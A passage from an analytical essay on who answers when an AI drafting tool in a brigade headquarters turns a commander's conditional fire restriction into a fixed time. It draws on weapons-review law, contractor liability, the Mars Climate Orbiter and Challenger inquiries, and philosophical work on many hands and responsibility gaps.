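Staff can also change the tool themselves. A captain who rewrites the drafting software's standing instructions, perhaps telling it to give every task a start time, could cause the bridge error without any update from the company. Lawyers are starting to discuss this kind of problem. *Legal Review of Weapons in the Context of Decentralized Development* (2026), from HLS PILAC, a Harvard programme on the law of armed conflict, describes a meeting the ICRC held in Kyiv in April 2026. Legal advisers, soldiers and engineers discussed how to conduct legal reviews when people outside the traditional arms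 industry help develop and modify weapons, and when armies add AI decision aids.

### How a condition would reach the officers

Suppose the reviewers approved the drafting tool on the condition that staff "check every time limit against the source". According to Buchan, such conditions should go into the rules of engagement or the equipment's operating procedures. The reviewers would send this one to the official who authorises the tool, who would put it in the instructions issued with the software. The brigade would copy it into its own staff procedures, and the chief of staff would assign the check to a named officer, since the condition would protect nobody until then.

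The condition could get lost before it reaches the officers checking the translation. States often classify their reviews, so the brigade might never learn why the condition exists. If the guns belong to an ally, as in one version of the example, those officers may serve in another army and never receive the instructions. The condition might also reach the brigade as one line in an order from division, and if the brigade uses AI to extract its tasks from that order, the AI could miss it.

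The condition's wording is also too loose. An officer could look up 0300 in the convoy timetable, which the AI also used, find it there and consider the time checked, much as the operations officer did. The condition wouldn't help if the tool had dropped the restriction altogether, because there would be no time limit to check. A better condition would make the officer start with the commander's words and find every "until" and "unless" in the order. Where nobody reads both languages, that is impossible, and the reviewers would do better to forbid using the tool for fire orders.

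Who has to answer depends on how far the condition was passed down. If it reached the brigade, and the brigade's procedures gave the comparison check to the operations officer, skipping the check could be dereliction of duty. If it reached the chief of staff and went no further, the chief of staff would have to explain why. If it stayed in a file at the ministry, the brigade could hardly be at fault for ignoring it.

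### Reviews and tests that do not happen

Most States probably do not review new weapons. Buchan quotes a 2019 estimate that "fewer than 20 countries" are known to do so, although more than 170 States have joined Additional Protocol I. The true number may be higher, since some States may review weapons secretly.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN discussions in June, argues that armed forces are adopting AI faster than they can test it and that the battlefield has become a testing ground. Under the law of war, attackers are expected to foresee the effects of what they use. Without proper tests, "neither legal reviews nor operational decisions rest on adequate information". The briefing holds suppliers partly responsible, noting that they amplify the message that armies must hurry and that some of their products were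 not originally designed for war. It does not accept that an army can make up for early fielding by withdrawing a faulty system later.

Human Rights Watch campaigns on this subject and wants an immediate moratorium on basing targeting decisions on AI. Its examples are mostly targeting systems, so they do not show how well anyone has tested tools that write or translate orders. But its reasoning applies to such a tool when it produces a fire order, because a commander who does not know that the tool drops conditions from orders cannot foresee what the order will do.

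Assaad, an engineer, and Dorsey, a lawyer, similarly criticize the commercial habit of releasing software early and fixing it later, which they think has spread to military purchasing. They also think Lavender and Gospel could in principle have passed an Article 36 review and that the trouble lay mainly in how Israeli forces used them, which is a reason not to expect too much from reviews.

If a State that has joined the Protocol adopts a new means of warfare without a review, it breaks Article 36 whether or not anyone dies. The treaty places the duty on the State, as the "High Contracting Party", so an official who forgets to arrange a review does not personally break it. Failing to arrange a review is not a crime under the Rome Statute, and the official would very rarely have the intent that a war crime requires. Only the State has broken the law, which fits the principle that States remain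 responsible for the AI they deploy in war. UN talks on autonomous weapons reaffirmed that principle, according to Alternatives Humanitaires (2026).

National rules can still apply to individuals. An officer who ignored orders to arrange a review could be charged with dereliction, but if nobody had such orders, there may be no one to discipline. Similarly, an official who authorised the tool after reading test results showing that it omitted conditions when translating has much more to explain than one who never received those results.

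### Suing the company

The company that made the tool is outside the chain of command, so the army cannot discipline it, but the injured and the families of the dead can sue it. Under product liability law, a manufacturer can be liable for harm caused by a defective design or a failure to warn of a danger. American courts have not settled whether software counts as a product, so plaintiffs would probably also sue for negligence. The company might be the only realistic defendant, because American soldiers generally cannot sue their own government for injuries in service.

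American law also gives military suppliers a special defence. It comes from the case of a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned after a crash during training. His father sued the manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outward, as the government's contract required. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that federal law blocks a claim over a design defect if:

- the government approved precise specifications;
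- the equipment conformed to them;
- the supplier warned the government about the dangers that the specifications entailed.

The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) that this defence generally does not cover stock models or defects that the government's specifications did not address. If the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity, state law can still require the maker to add a safety feature, because the maker can comply with both the contract and the law.

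The company's defence would therefore depend largely on what the army had asked for. If the army bought a general commercial model and asked only for orders in the correct format, the contract did not mention conditions, and the company would probably have no special defence. But the company could rely on the defence if the army's specification required a clock time in every fire task, the company warned that this would turn conditions into times, the army insisted anyway, and the software met the specification. The official who wrote the specification would then have to explain the shelling. The defence also gives companies a reason to warn the army, because a company that keeps quiet about a known danger cannot use it.

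The 2026 case also concerned harm in a war zone. In 2016 a Taliban operative working for one of Fluor's subcontractors at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan set off a suicide vest, killing five people and wounding seventeen. The US Army found Fluor primarily responsible because it had supervised him poorly. Winston Hencely, a soldier badly injured when he confronted the bomber, sued Fluor, but the lower courts held that federal law barred claims arising from combat activities under military command. The Supreme Court disagreed, six to three, because the military had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct Hencely complained of. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reports that claimants can now go ahead by showing that what the contractor did differed from what the government wanted.

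The software turned the commander's condition into a time, which looks like such a gap. But the company would reply that five officers and a commander had approved the sentence, so the order to fire was the army's own decision. In his dissent, Justice Samuel Alito predicted this kind of defence, arguing that Fluor would blame the military and that the case would draw state courts into judging decisions about war. His prediction seems sound for the bridge order, where both sides would want to question all five reviewers.

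The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) lists ways Congress could respond, from leaving the matter to the courts to giving contractors broad protection by statute. Broad protection would also remove one way to find out what the company knew. A lawsuit can force a maker to produce its test records, which might show the families whether anyone had noticed that the tool dropped conditions in translation. The government might try to keep some of those records secret.

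### Limits written into the contract

A company can also try to control its exposure by restricting how customers use its product. OpenAI, for example, reportedly refused to take any part in targeting in the drone contest. If the contract for the drafting tool had forbidden its use on fire orders, the company could fairly say that the brigade had misused the tool.

By contrast, the Pentagon's January strategy gave officials 180 days to put standard "any lawful use" wording into contracts for AI services, Defense One (2026) reports. Drafting a fire order is a lawful use, so a company that signs such a contract will find it harder to argue that its product was never meant for that. The company therefore has more reason to test the tool on fire orders or warn the army about its weaknesses.

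A supplier that insists on limits may lose the business. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, a risk to the military supply chain after a dispute over the company's restrictions on use. In August 2026 a federal judge in California called the label "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*), but the ruling left the Pentagon free to reject Claude because of those restrictions (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). In September a federal appeals court in Washington found "ample support" for the label, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Whatever the final outcome, a smaller company would have good reason to accept the army's terms.

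Armies can put their own demands into the same contracts. Assaad and Dorsey want States to make suppliers show that a system complies with the law before States buy it. For a drafting tool, the contract could require the company to disclose known patterns of error, give notice of updates and let army testers run their own cases. The Lieber Institute article found that contracts and trade secrets can stop companies from sharing such information. A ministry has the most power to remove those obstacles before it signs. If it bought the tool without asking for the company's error records, it would struggle to blame the company for withholding them.

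## The organisation as the party at fault

If the army replaced all five reviewers of the bridge order with equally competent officers and gave them the same assignments, they would pass the order for the same reasons, and the guns would still open fire on the convoy at 0300. On this view the fault lies with the organisation, which divided the checking among the reviewers but assigned no one to compare the AI's draft with the commander's words.

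Holding the organisation at fault explains how a disaster can follow when nearly everyone behaves reasonably. But an organisation can't feel guilt or go to prison, and its members may use it to avoid blame.

### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He was writing about modern governments, where so many officials contribute to each decision that blame is hard to place, and he thought the two usual answers to this problem distorted the idea of responsibility.

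Under the hierarchical answer, blame falls on whoever stands highest in the chain of authority, in the example the commander who signed. Thompson objected that leaders control their subordinates only imperfectly. *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson 2014) adds that a political leader who publicly "takes responsibility" typically suffers few consequences, and that the gesture often ends the search for others at fault. Armies do remove commanders, so the point about consequences is weaker for them, but a removal can still end the search. If the division dismisses the brigade commander the next morning, it may never ask why nobody had the job of reading the transcript.

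Under the collective answer, the whole group is at fault, or the organisation as a single body. Thompson objects that this makes everyone equally guilty or excuses everyone. The intelligence officer, who had almost no reason to think about the convoy, would be as guilty or as blameless as the chief of staff, who assigned the checks. The collective answer also still involves individuals, because particular people have to bear the penalty and carry out the reforms.

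Thompson preferred personal responsibility. People are responsible for an outcome insofar as their acts or omissions helped to cause it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. This allows for degrees, and it reaches more people than one might expect, because on inspection many of the usual excuses fail. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, works through several that the brigade's officers might offer:

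- "Someone else would have passed it anyway." If this excuses one reviewer it excuses each of the others in turn, and nobody is left.
- "I didn't know the tool did that." An official need not have foreseen the particular mistake. It is enough that mistakes of that kind were probable.
- "I had no choice." This usually means that the choices were all bad, so an inquiry should ask which alternatives were realistic. For a commander with no linguist, there may have been few.

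He also recommends describing the outcome narrowly, because it is hard to say who caused "the shelling of the convoy" and much easier to say who could have had someone compare the fire paragraph with the transcript.

Even so, Thompson accepts that personal responsibility has limits. After an inquiry has blamed everyone as far as it fairly can, the harm is often still greater than all the individual faults together. An officer who failed to ask one question has committed a small fault, but the people in the convoy are dead. Thompson also makes clear in *The Problem of Many Hands* (2004, a reprint of the original essay) that he does not think degrees of fault should determine each person's share of the compensation.

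The philosophers Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart later narrowed the term "many hands" to cases where the collective can reasonably be held responsible but none of the individuals can, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*. By that definition, the bridge order qualifies only if the commander, the chief of staff and everyone else involved are all blameless, which is doubtful.

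Braham and van Hees distinguish a "void", where none of the people involved is responsible for the outcome, from "fragmented" responsibility, where different people are responsible for different features of it. The five reviews resemble fragmentation in that the intelligence officer was responsible for the location and the operations officer for the time. But those features came out right, and nobody was responsible for the condition about the convoy, which went wrong.

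### What computers add

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that accountability was eroding in societies that delegate important work to computers. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) revisit her argument for machine learning and set out the four barriers to accountability she described. One is many hands, and the others concern software and the people who sell it.

She called one of these "bugs", where developers can shrug off a failure by treating software errors as unavoidable. A supplier who says of the bridge order that all language models make mistakes is doing this. The excuse is harder to answer than it was in 1996, because nobody can point to the faulty line of code that turned "until" into "from". But a tester can still count how often the error happens, so a supplier who doesn't know about the pattern may have chosen not to find out.

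Another barrier is the computer as scapegoat. It is true that the AI got the bridge order wrong, but a headquarters could present that as the full explanation. The last barrier is "ownership without liability", the software industry's habit of holding property rights in its products while denying responsibility for what they do.

The barriers reinforce one another here. The supplier can blame unavoidable errors, the brigade can blame the supplier's software, and each reviewer can blame the other four. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, Nissenbaum was mainly concerned with answerability rather than with who pays. By her standard, a settlement between the supplier and the families would not be enough if nobody ever explained how the condition disappeared.

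### The Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter, a weather satellite, was lost on 23 September 1999, the day it reached Mars. Nobody died, but the technical failure closely resembles the one in the bridge order. Software passed on a correct measurement in a form that changed its meaning, and trained people worked with the result for months because it looked normal. Arthur Stephenson, chairman of the investigation board, described the error in a press release on SpaceNews as a "failed translation of English units into metric units".

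Lockheed Martin Astronautics in Denver built and operated the spacecraft, while the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), a NASA centre in California, managed the mission and navigated the spacecraft. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) explains how the error passed between them. Sunlight pushed unevenly on the spacecraft's single, lopsided solar panel, and flywheels absorbed the resulting twist. When the wheels were spinning too fast, small thrusters fired to slow them. Each firing also nudged the spacecraft off course, so the navigators needed to know how hard the thrusters had pushed.

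Software on the ground calculated the push and wrote it into a file. The file's specification required newton-seconds, the metric unit, but the software wrote pound-force seconds. One pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so the navigation software treated every firing as about 4.45 times weaker than it was. Engineers had also dropped a daily flip of the spacecraft that would have cancelled the effect of the sunlight, without telling the navigators, so the firings happened 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected.

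A file containing "1" was as believable as an order containing "0300". The readers could see a number in the right place, but they could not tell from the number alone what it meant.

Formatting errors kept the navigators from using the files for the first four months. Within a week of starting to use them, in April 1999, they saw signs that the data understated the firings. But they could measure motion only along the line between the spacecraft and Earth, and most of the push was at right angles to it. They had doubts about their results through the spring and summer but "only informally reported" them, using e-mail instead of the project's formal procedure for reporting anomalies, whose purpose some members of the team did not understand. As the spacecraft approached Mars, one method of calculating its path kept putting it closer to the planet than the others did, and nobody resolved the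 difference.

The spacecraft was meant to pass 226 kilometres above Mars at its closest. In the final week the estimate fell to between 150 and 170 kilometres, and about an hour before arrival it fell to as little as 110. The lowest altitude the spacecraft could survive was 80 kilometres. A spare course correction might have raised its path, and members of the team discussed one, but nobody had done the analysis or written the procedure for it, and the commands already on board left no time. The spacecraft's true altitude at its closest was about 57 kilometres. It either broke up in the atmosphere or flew back out into orbit around the Sun.

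Four days later the navigators consulted the spacecraft engineers about the discrepancies. Two days after that, they had the explanation.

The board also identified a check that might have exposed the error early. The spacecraft's own computer calculated the same pushes in the correct units and sent them to Earth, but the navigators did not know these figures existed until long after launch. Comparing them with the tracking data would have been like checking the bridge order against the transcript.

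The board named a single root cause, the failure to use metric units in the ground software. It listed eight contributing causes:

- engineers failed to detect that they were modelling the spacecraft's velocity changes wrongly;
- the navigators were unfamiliar with the spacecraft;
- nobody carried out the spare course correction;
- systems engineers handled the move from development to operations poorly;
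- the project's teams communicated badly;
- the navigation team had too few people;
- training was inadequate;
- the checking of ground software was inadequate.

NASA defines a "root cause" as the first act or omission in the chain that somebody could have controlled systematically, which need not be where most of the blame belongs. An inquiry that applied this definition to the bridge order might call the AI's changed sentence the root cause and the missing comparison a contributing cause, although a headquarters has far more control over the comparison. By contrast, JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, an early NASA statement, attributes the loss to the failure of the agency's checks to detect a simple error.

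A second report, NASA (2000), examined the organisation more closely. The board repeatedly asked people "Who's in charge?" and noticed hesitation in the answers. JPL's wider management had shown "little or no ownership" of the mission until it failed. During operations, the project had no mission systems engineer to connect the people who ran the spacecraft with those who ran the ground systems. The file with the wrong units had a written specification, an author and a reader, but no one was responsible for checking that the author had followed the specification and that the reader understood the result.

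### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. A presidential commission led by William Rogers found that the physical cause was a failed joint in the right-hand solid rocket booster, where rubber O-rings should have held back hot gas. Cold makes rubber stiff, and an engineer compared pressing a cold O-ring into the gap to shoving a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack.

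NASA's review process had four levels. At Level IV, contractors certified in writing that their parts were ready to fly. At Level III, NASA's project managers reviewed those certificates. Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, was at Level II, and Jesse Moore, the headquarters official in charge of space flight, was at Level I.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced what each level of management had known. Since 1982 NASA had classed the O-rings as parts that had no backup and whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985, after damage to a seal, the booster project imposed a formal constraint on further launches. Lawrence Mulloy, the Level III manager of the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, then waived it for six flights in a row. Aldrich and Moore knew of neither the constraint nor the waivers. Joseph Kilminster, a vice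 president of the contractor Morton Thiokol, signed the certificate for Challenger's boosters on 9 January without mentioning the seals. The commission did not find them mentioned anywhere in several inches of readiness paperwork.

On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol's engineers heard that the night would be very cold. That evening, in a teleconference with Marshall, they recommended against launching with the seals below 53 degrees Fahrenheit (about 12 degrees Celsius), the lowest seal temperature on any earlier flight. The forecast for launch time was 26 degrees (about minus 3). Kilminster said he could not recommend a launch. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was "appalled" by the advice but would not launch against it. Mulloy complained that the new limit might ground the shuttle until April.

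Thiokol's team asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, went on arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior executive then told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision. Kilminster returned to the call, read out the reasons for launching, and faxed them with his signature.

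The people above Mulloy received very little of this. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, had decided not to take the matter to Level II. When he and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich at about 11:30 that night, they discussed the booster recovery ships but not the seals. At five in the morning they told William Lucas, Marshall's director, that there had been a concern and that the two sides had resolved it. Lucas testified that he did not pass this on partly because he had seen the document Kilminster signed. Moore, Aldrich and the launch director testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The launch director said he would not have launched if he had known of the 53-degree limit.

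The engineers' advice, like the commander's original order, set a condition. They wanted NASA to wait until the seals were warm enough, whenever that might be. The fax gave the people above them a recommendation to launch at a set time that morning, with a signature vouching for it. Thiokol's managers knew about the condition and chose to drop it, but nobody in the brigade knew that the AI had dropped the condition from the order.

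The teleconference also reversed the burden of proof. In a normal readiness review, contractors had to show that it was safe to fly. Lund testified that they tried that night to prove the motor would fail, and could not. An article in The Space Review argues that managers of the Mars Climate Orbiter similarly would not respond to the navigators' concerns until they could "prove the probe was off course". The AI's change to the bridge order had a similar effect, since the guns could now fire without anyone's word. An officer who raises a doubt in the last ten minutes of planning may also find that the staff wants proof that the order is wrong before it will delay.

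### Concealment or habit

The Rogers commission put much of the blame on managers. It found that Marshall's management tended to contain serious problems instead of reporting them upwards, and that Thiokol's management reversed its advice at Marshall's urging "in order to accommodate a major customer". According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of Marshall, the commission's verdict was that managers knew or should have known of the hazard, failed to tell senior officials or reduce the risk, and so failed to prevent a predictable accident.

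The sociologist Diane Vaughan disagreed in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, published on the tenth anniversary of the disaster and discussed in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. She concluded that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules. Over several years, they and their engineers had seen damaged seals, analysed the damage, judged the risk acceptable and flown again. Each safe return made the next piece of damage look more ordinary. Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" for the way a group comes to accept as normal something it would once have treated as a warning.

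The two accounts lead to different remedies. If managers concealed a known danger, NASA should punish them and insist on honest reporting. If they sincerely thought the danger was ordinary, honest managers in the same posts would probably have launched too.

Evidence gathered by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident gives Vaughan considerable support. Aldrich testified that the booster project had not classed erosion of the seals as an anomaly, so nobody had to log it and the reports that should have alerted him did not exist. In its chapter on the history of the joint, the commission itself described managers at NASA and Thiokol who at first did not see the faulty design as a problem, then did not fix it, and finally accepted the danger as part of flying. Mulloy later maintained that the teleconference was a Level III matter and that Level III had settled it.

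Her account is less persuasive about the night before the launch. By then Boisjoly and Thompson no longer accepted the risk and had said so at length. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, told NASA's managers that he would not want to explain a failure to a board of inquiry. Habit may explain why Mulloy disagreed with these men, but it is a much weaker explanation for why he did not mention their objections when he telephoned Aldrich half an hour later. The better reading is that normalisation explains most of what happened in the years before the launch, and that decisions by particular managers explain much of what happened that evening.

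The same thing could happen in a brigade. In the invented figures from earlier, one convoy in five runs late, so four times out of five the AI can replace a condition with a time without causing harm. Five such orders in a row would pass without harm about one time in three, and a staff that saw this happen would have some reason to think the tool reliable.

Normalisation in Vaughan's sense requires more than luck, however, because people must also see a deviation and accept it. The booster engineers had inspected the returned seals and seen the soot. A staff that never compares its orders with the transcripts has not seen a deviation, so it cannot have accepted one. But if the chief of staff had noticed the tool turning conditions into times and let it pass because the times always worked out, that would be similar to Mulloy's waiver, and the chief of staff would have to answer for it.

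### What carries over to a headquarters

The strongest parallel is the Mars Climate Orbiter, where one company wrote a file, another organisation read it, and nobody was responsible for the interface between them. In the brigade, the commander spoke, the software wrote the order, and five officers read it. In both cases there were competent people on each side, and the mistake happened in the handover. The bridge order may be the worse case, because the orbiter file had a specification that said which units to use, while no document told the AI or anyone else that conditions in an order had to be preserved.

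Doubts that were never passed up are a less exact parallel, because in the example no reviewer had any doubts about the order. The comparison fits the weeks beforehand better. A captain might notice that the tool has dropped an "unless" from an order, put it back by hand and mention it only to a friend. The order would then be correct, but the brigade would have lost its best chance of learning about the fault. JPL's navigators did much the same when they raised their doubts in e-mails. The Fort Polk captains, by contrast, published their list of the AI's mistakes, though only after the exercise.

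The two cases are less alike in the time available. The orbiter's navigators had five months between the first sign of trouble and the loss, while the brigade may have ninety minutes for the whole order. NASA also ran short of time as the spacecraft neared Mars, but only after a long period in which people could have prepared. A headquarters that normally works in a hurry has to decide before planning starts who will compare the texts.

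The brigade also faces an enemy. Postponing the Challenger launch would have cost NASA money and embarrassed it, but if the brigade holds its fire, supply trucks may cross the bridge and the troops they supply may kill somebody the next day. This makes it harder to say that the organisation should always have chosen delay. It does not excuse skipping a check that takes a few minutes, at least where somebody in the headquarters can read both texts.

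Military officers learn to carry out a decision once the commander has made it, and the chief of staff who designed the review may also write their appraisals, so they may be slow to criticise the review. Thiokol's engineers faced milder pressure of this kind from their own managers, and Boisjoly, after making his case, accepted management's right to decide. But military discipline also allows quick changes. A commander can order a comparison check tonight and have it tomorrow, whereas NASA had to work through contracts and separate institutions, and its investigators could only recommend changes.

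### Whether blaming the system excuses everyone

Critics can object, with some force, that organisations say "the system failed" when they want to protect their people. In *Metric mishap caused loss of NASA orbiter*, a 1999 news report, the JPL administrator Tom Gavin said that nobody was pointing fingers at Lockheed Martin. He called the loss "an end-to-end process problem", which was a fair description but also a comfortable one for everybody involved.

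Thompson takes the objection seriously and uses the example of the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001. The commission chose not to assign individual blame because, as one of its chairmen later explained, a list of culprits would have divided its members. In its report, it blamed a "failure of imagination" and said that agencies had not shared information, without naming the people who had failed to share it. Thompson argues that this made the report less just and also less useful, because a reformer can't redesign a post without knowing who held it, what that person decided, and what else they could realistically have done.

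People design organisations, and Thompson proposes shifting attention from responsibility for the outcome to responsibility for that design. Officials who had the authority and knowledge to repair a defective process but did not would answer for the harm that follows. In the brigade, the chief of staff assigned the five checks, an officer wrote the standing procedures that listed them, and the commander approved those procedures. Someone higher up issued the tool without telling brigades to compare its drafts with the source. None of them can excuse themselves by saying they only did their part, because their job was to set up the process.

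Thompson admits that the search for the people who designed a procedure can run into the problem of many hands again. A large institution's procedures grow over decades, the people who knew of a defect may have lacked the power to fix it, and some of them will have retired. This is a difficulty for the army as a whole, which gave each staff section its own part of an order long before AI. The difficulty is much smaller inside a brigade, where somebody probably wrote the procedure for the new tool within the past year and may still work there.

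How much the designers deserve blame depends on when the shelling happened. Before anyone had reported that the tool altered conditions, a chief of staff who kept the usual five checks made an understandable mistake, though the general unreliability of AI drafts was reason enough to reconsider them. Leaving the checks unchanged after the first convoy would be far harder to forgive. Thompson therefore focuses mainly on future responsibility. He argues that an investigation should identify the structural defects and individual errors, and that the organisation should then name particular people to oversee the structure, so that everyone knows whom to blame for later failures. He concedes the irony of addressing the problem of many hands by involving more people.

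Naming an overseer can also be unjust. If the brigade made a captain responsible for the review process without the power to change it, the captain would simply be a new person to blame. Thompson requires overseers to be both independent and knowledgeable, and he recognises that these requirements conflict. An officer on the chief of staff's team would know how the reviews work but might hesitate to report that the chief of staff had designed them badly. An inspector from the division could report that freely but might never learn that the staff had stopped reading the transcripts.

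## Whether anyone is responsible, and what the State owes

Every answer so far has identified somebody to question about the bridge order, although some of the faults were small, such as failing to ask where 0300 came from. Some philosophers argue that an inquiry into a machine's mistake can end with nobody to blame. The commander, the reviewers, the company and the ministry might each have a sound excuse, even though the people in the convoy died. Under international law, a State can owe a remedy for what its forces did even if no individual committed a crime.

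### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). Makers and operators traditionally answer for a machine because they decide how it behaves. But neither can fully predict the behaviour of a machine that learns, because it comes partly from training and experience. Matthias thought it unfair to blame people for what they could not predict or control. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or live with harms that no one can be held responsible for under its usual ideas of responsibility.

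Robert Sparrow applied the idea to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly signaled their surrender. A human pilot who did this would be a war criminal. The programmers, however, may have warned the army that the system could attack the wrong targets, and they did not make its choices. The officer who launched it took a risk, but the more the machine decides for itself, the less fair it is to blame the officer for what it does. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons, since a just war requires that somebody can answer for the deaths.

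The argument has three premises:

- People deserve blame for a harm only if they had control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
- When a learning machine causes a harm, no maker or user had both control and foresight.
- The machine itself cannot deserve blame.

If all three are true, nobody deserves blame. The argument can hold even when control and foresight both exist, because different people may have them. A company's testers may know the tool's faults but have no control over a particular order, while the commander who can refuse to sign the order may not know about the faults.

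### How wide the gap is at the bridge

In Sparrow's example, the machine chooses the target and drops the bombs, but in the bridge order, the AI only wrote a sentence. Several people could have stopped the order before the guns fired, so they had enough control.

Foresight is the harder question, because nobody foresaw that the tool would turn this particular condition into 0300. But blame does not normally depend on foreseeing the exact accident. A driver who speeds past a school and hits a child is to blame even if he did not foresee which child he would hit. After the errors at Fort Polk, an officer who uses such a tool should expect mistakes, and that is enough to blame the commander who signed the English version, at least a little.

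The argument gets stronger as fewer people are involved, first with the commander who has no linguist to check a translation, and most of all where software converts speech directly into instructions for drones. The drone case is closest to Sparrow's, but even there the commander chose to attack the bridge and the machine changed only the time of the attack.

Johannes Himmelreich disputes the premise about control in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019). On his account, a commander controls an outcome if it depends reliably on the commander's choice, so that one available choice would bring it about and another would prevent it. Commanders do not direct a soldier's every movement either, yet people hold them responsible for the missions they order. A commander who decides whether to use a machine, and within what limits, can have the same kind of control over what it does. At the bridge,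 the commander could have told a captain to write the fire restriction by hand. This seems right, but it does not settle the matter of foresight, because a commander can have complete control over whether to use a tool without knowing that it drops conditions.

Himmelreich also gives a useful test, which is that a gap exists only if the machine did something for which a human in its place would have deserved blame. In Sparrow's example that human would be a war criminal, so the gap is very large. In the bridge order, the human would be a tired captain who wrote "from" where the commander had said "until", and who might expect a reprimand. The AI cannot be reprimanded, so some blame falls on no one, but only as much as the captain would have deserved. The commander, the chief of staff and the people who issued the tool are no less to blame because software did the drafting.

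### Denying the gap or welcoming it

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that there is any responsibility gap. He argues that responsibility consists of asking people for explanations, judging what their acts reveal about their character, and imposing consequences, and that each of these practices can continue without the others. After the shelling, the families could demand an explanation from the commander and the ministry. The army could withdraw or correct the software, which would achieve part of what punishment is for.

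This fits the broad sense of accountability, but the company may be able to explain only that its model sometimes makes such mistakes. Withdrawing the software prevents the next mistake but doesn't identify anyone who did wrong, and some of the families will want that more than a correction.

In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), John Danaher accepts that responsibility gaps exist and argues that some are welcome. Some choices are tragic because every option wrongs somebody, as when a doctor has one ventilator and two patients. People cope by pretending that the choice was easy, by handing it to someone else, or by making it and living with the guilt. Handing it to another person only moves the burden, but handing it to a machine may remove it. Nobody then answers for the choice, which Danaher thinks is sometimes an acceptable drawback.

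Whether to hold fire at the bridge was one of the tragic choices that commanders regularly face, and the commander in the example had already chosen to put the ambulances first. The AI's mistranslation accidentally reversed that choice. Danaher's argument is about choices that people knowingly hand to a machine, and nobody at this headquarters knew that the mistranslation had reversed the commander's.

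### Voids among people

*Responsibility Voids* (Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees, 2011) showed that even an ordinary committee, with no machine involved, can cause a harm for which no member is responsible. A member may not be responsible because their vote made no causal difference, because they had no acceptable alternative, or because they could not have known what would follow.

Voting on an issue in parts can also produce a decision that no voter supports. The philosopher Philip Pettit uses cases like this to argue that groups can be responsible in their own right. Suppose, contrary to practice, that three officers decided whether to fire by majority vote on three questions, and that the guns fired only if the majority answered yes to all three.

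| | Lawful target? | Convoy clear? | Worth the shells? | Own conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A | Yes | Yes | No | Hold fire |
| Officer B | Yes | No | Yes | Hold fire |
| Officer C | No | Yes | Yes | Hold fire |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fire |

All three officers think the guns should not fire, but the guns fire anyway. No software is involved that could be blamed or improved, and each officer can say that they voted honestly and were outvoted on the point that mattered to them.

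A headquarters avoids this trap because nobody can outvote the commander. But the example helps separate two problems in the bridge order. A drafting tool that never altered a condition would remove the gap, because no machine would be making the mistake, but a human drafter's slip could still pass the same five reviewers.

### The State answers for its forces

International law treats the State as a single body, so the State's responsibility depends little on which of its officers was careless. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces" and requires it to pay compensation, "if the case demands", for violating the Geneva Conventions or the Protocol. The Hague Convention of 1907 on land warfare already contained almost the same rule.

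The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the general rules in its articles on State responsibility (2001). The articles are not a treaty, but courts treat many of them as customary law. A State is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Under Article 4, the conduct of any State organ is attributable to the State, whatever the organ's rank, so this covers gunners as well as generals. Under Article 7, this remains true if the organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions while acting in its official capacity. The State therefore could not avoid responsibility by proving that the division had forbidden brigades to use AI for fire orders.

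Neither article depends on anyone's state of mind. According to the Commission's commentary, fault matters only if the particular obligation requires it. The AI therefore makes little difference to attribution. The officers who issued the order and the soldiers who fired the guns all acted for the State. If a drone had acted on a converted sentence, the conduct of the unit that launched it would still be attributable to the State.

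When the guns belong to an ally, two States may be involved. Under Article 6 of the Commission's articles, an organ that one State places at the disposal of another can count as the second State's organ while it exercises that State's authority. Coalition members usually keep too much command over their own troops for this to apply, so the ally would normally answer for its gunners and the commander's State for its own officers' part in the order. If both are responsible for the same wrongful act, the injured State can claim against either under Article 47, but it cannot recover more than its loss.

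### Mistakes that break no rule

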